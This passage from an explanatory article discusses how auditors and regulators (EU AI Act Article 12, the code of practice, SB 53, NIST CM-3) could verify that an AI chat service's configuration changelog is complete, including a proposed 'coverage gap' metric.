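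That result would show that the log was incomplete. An auditor might still give a favourable opinion on the operator's controls, because auditors usually assess whether controls keep a risk acceptably low. GAO rates this risk as low, moderate or high. A "low risk" rating in an audit report doesn't mean that every change had an entry.

### Legal requirements in late 2026

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. These records could help with reverse tracing if they included a configuration digest, but an event log isn't the same as a complete history of settings.

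The rule doesn't apply yet. In May 2026, *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (Dumbris, 2026) reported a provisional agreement to postpone it, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. This category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. A general chat service would probably fall outside it unless someone used the service for one of these purposes, such as screening job applicants.

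The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models did not move. The EU's code of practice for these models develops those duties with measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. But Abraham and Bucknall found that the Act and the code often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. The obligations also apply mainly to the model, while many changes affect the prompts, classifiers and routing around it.

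The European Commission's guidelines give a numerical test, based on computing power, for whether a modification is substantial. The test is meant mainly for fine-tuning. Raising the chat service's threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 takes almost no computing power, so such a test would not catch the change, however many harmful requests it let through.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law for developers of the most capable models, based on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. The reporting duty helps only after somebody has noticed an incident. None of these three sets of rules appears to require an operator to prove that its configuration log is complete. NIST's CM-3(1) comes closer because it calls for documenting all changes, but organisations select and adapt this control, and documenting changes does not prove that none is missing.

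Regulators could ask operators to measure how much a changelog omits instead of proving that it is complete. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring a "coverage gap", the proportion of deployed versions that have no changelog entry. Outsiders would have to monitor a service for a long time to estimate it, but an operator with request-level digests could calculate it directly. If the chat service ran 200 distinct configurations in a year and three had no entry, the gap would be 1.5%. Operators would also need to report how many requests the unlogged configurations handled, because the gap counts a configuration that ran for four minutes the same as one that ran for months.

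Until the law requires something similar, customers can ask for it in their contracts. The IIA recommends a right-to-audit clause in agreements with outside suppliers. For an auditor to test whether a change log is complete, the clause would have to give access to production evidence as well as to the log.
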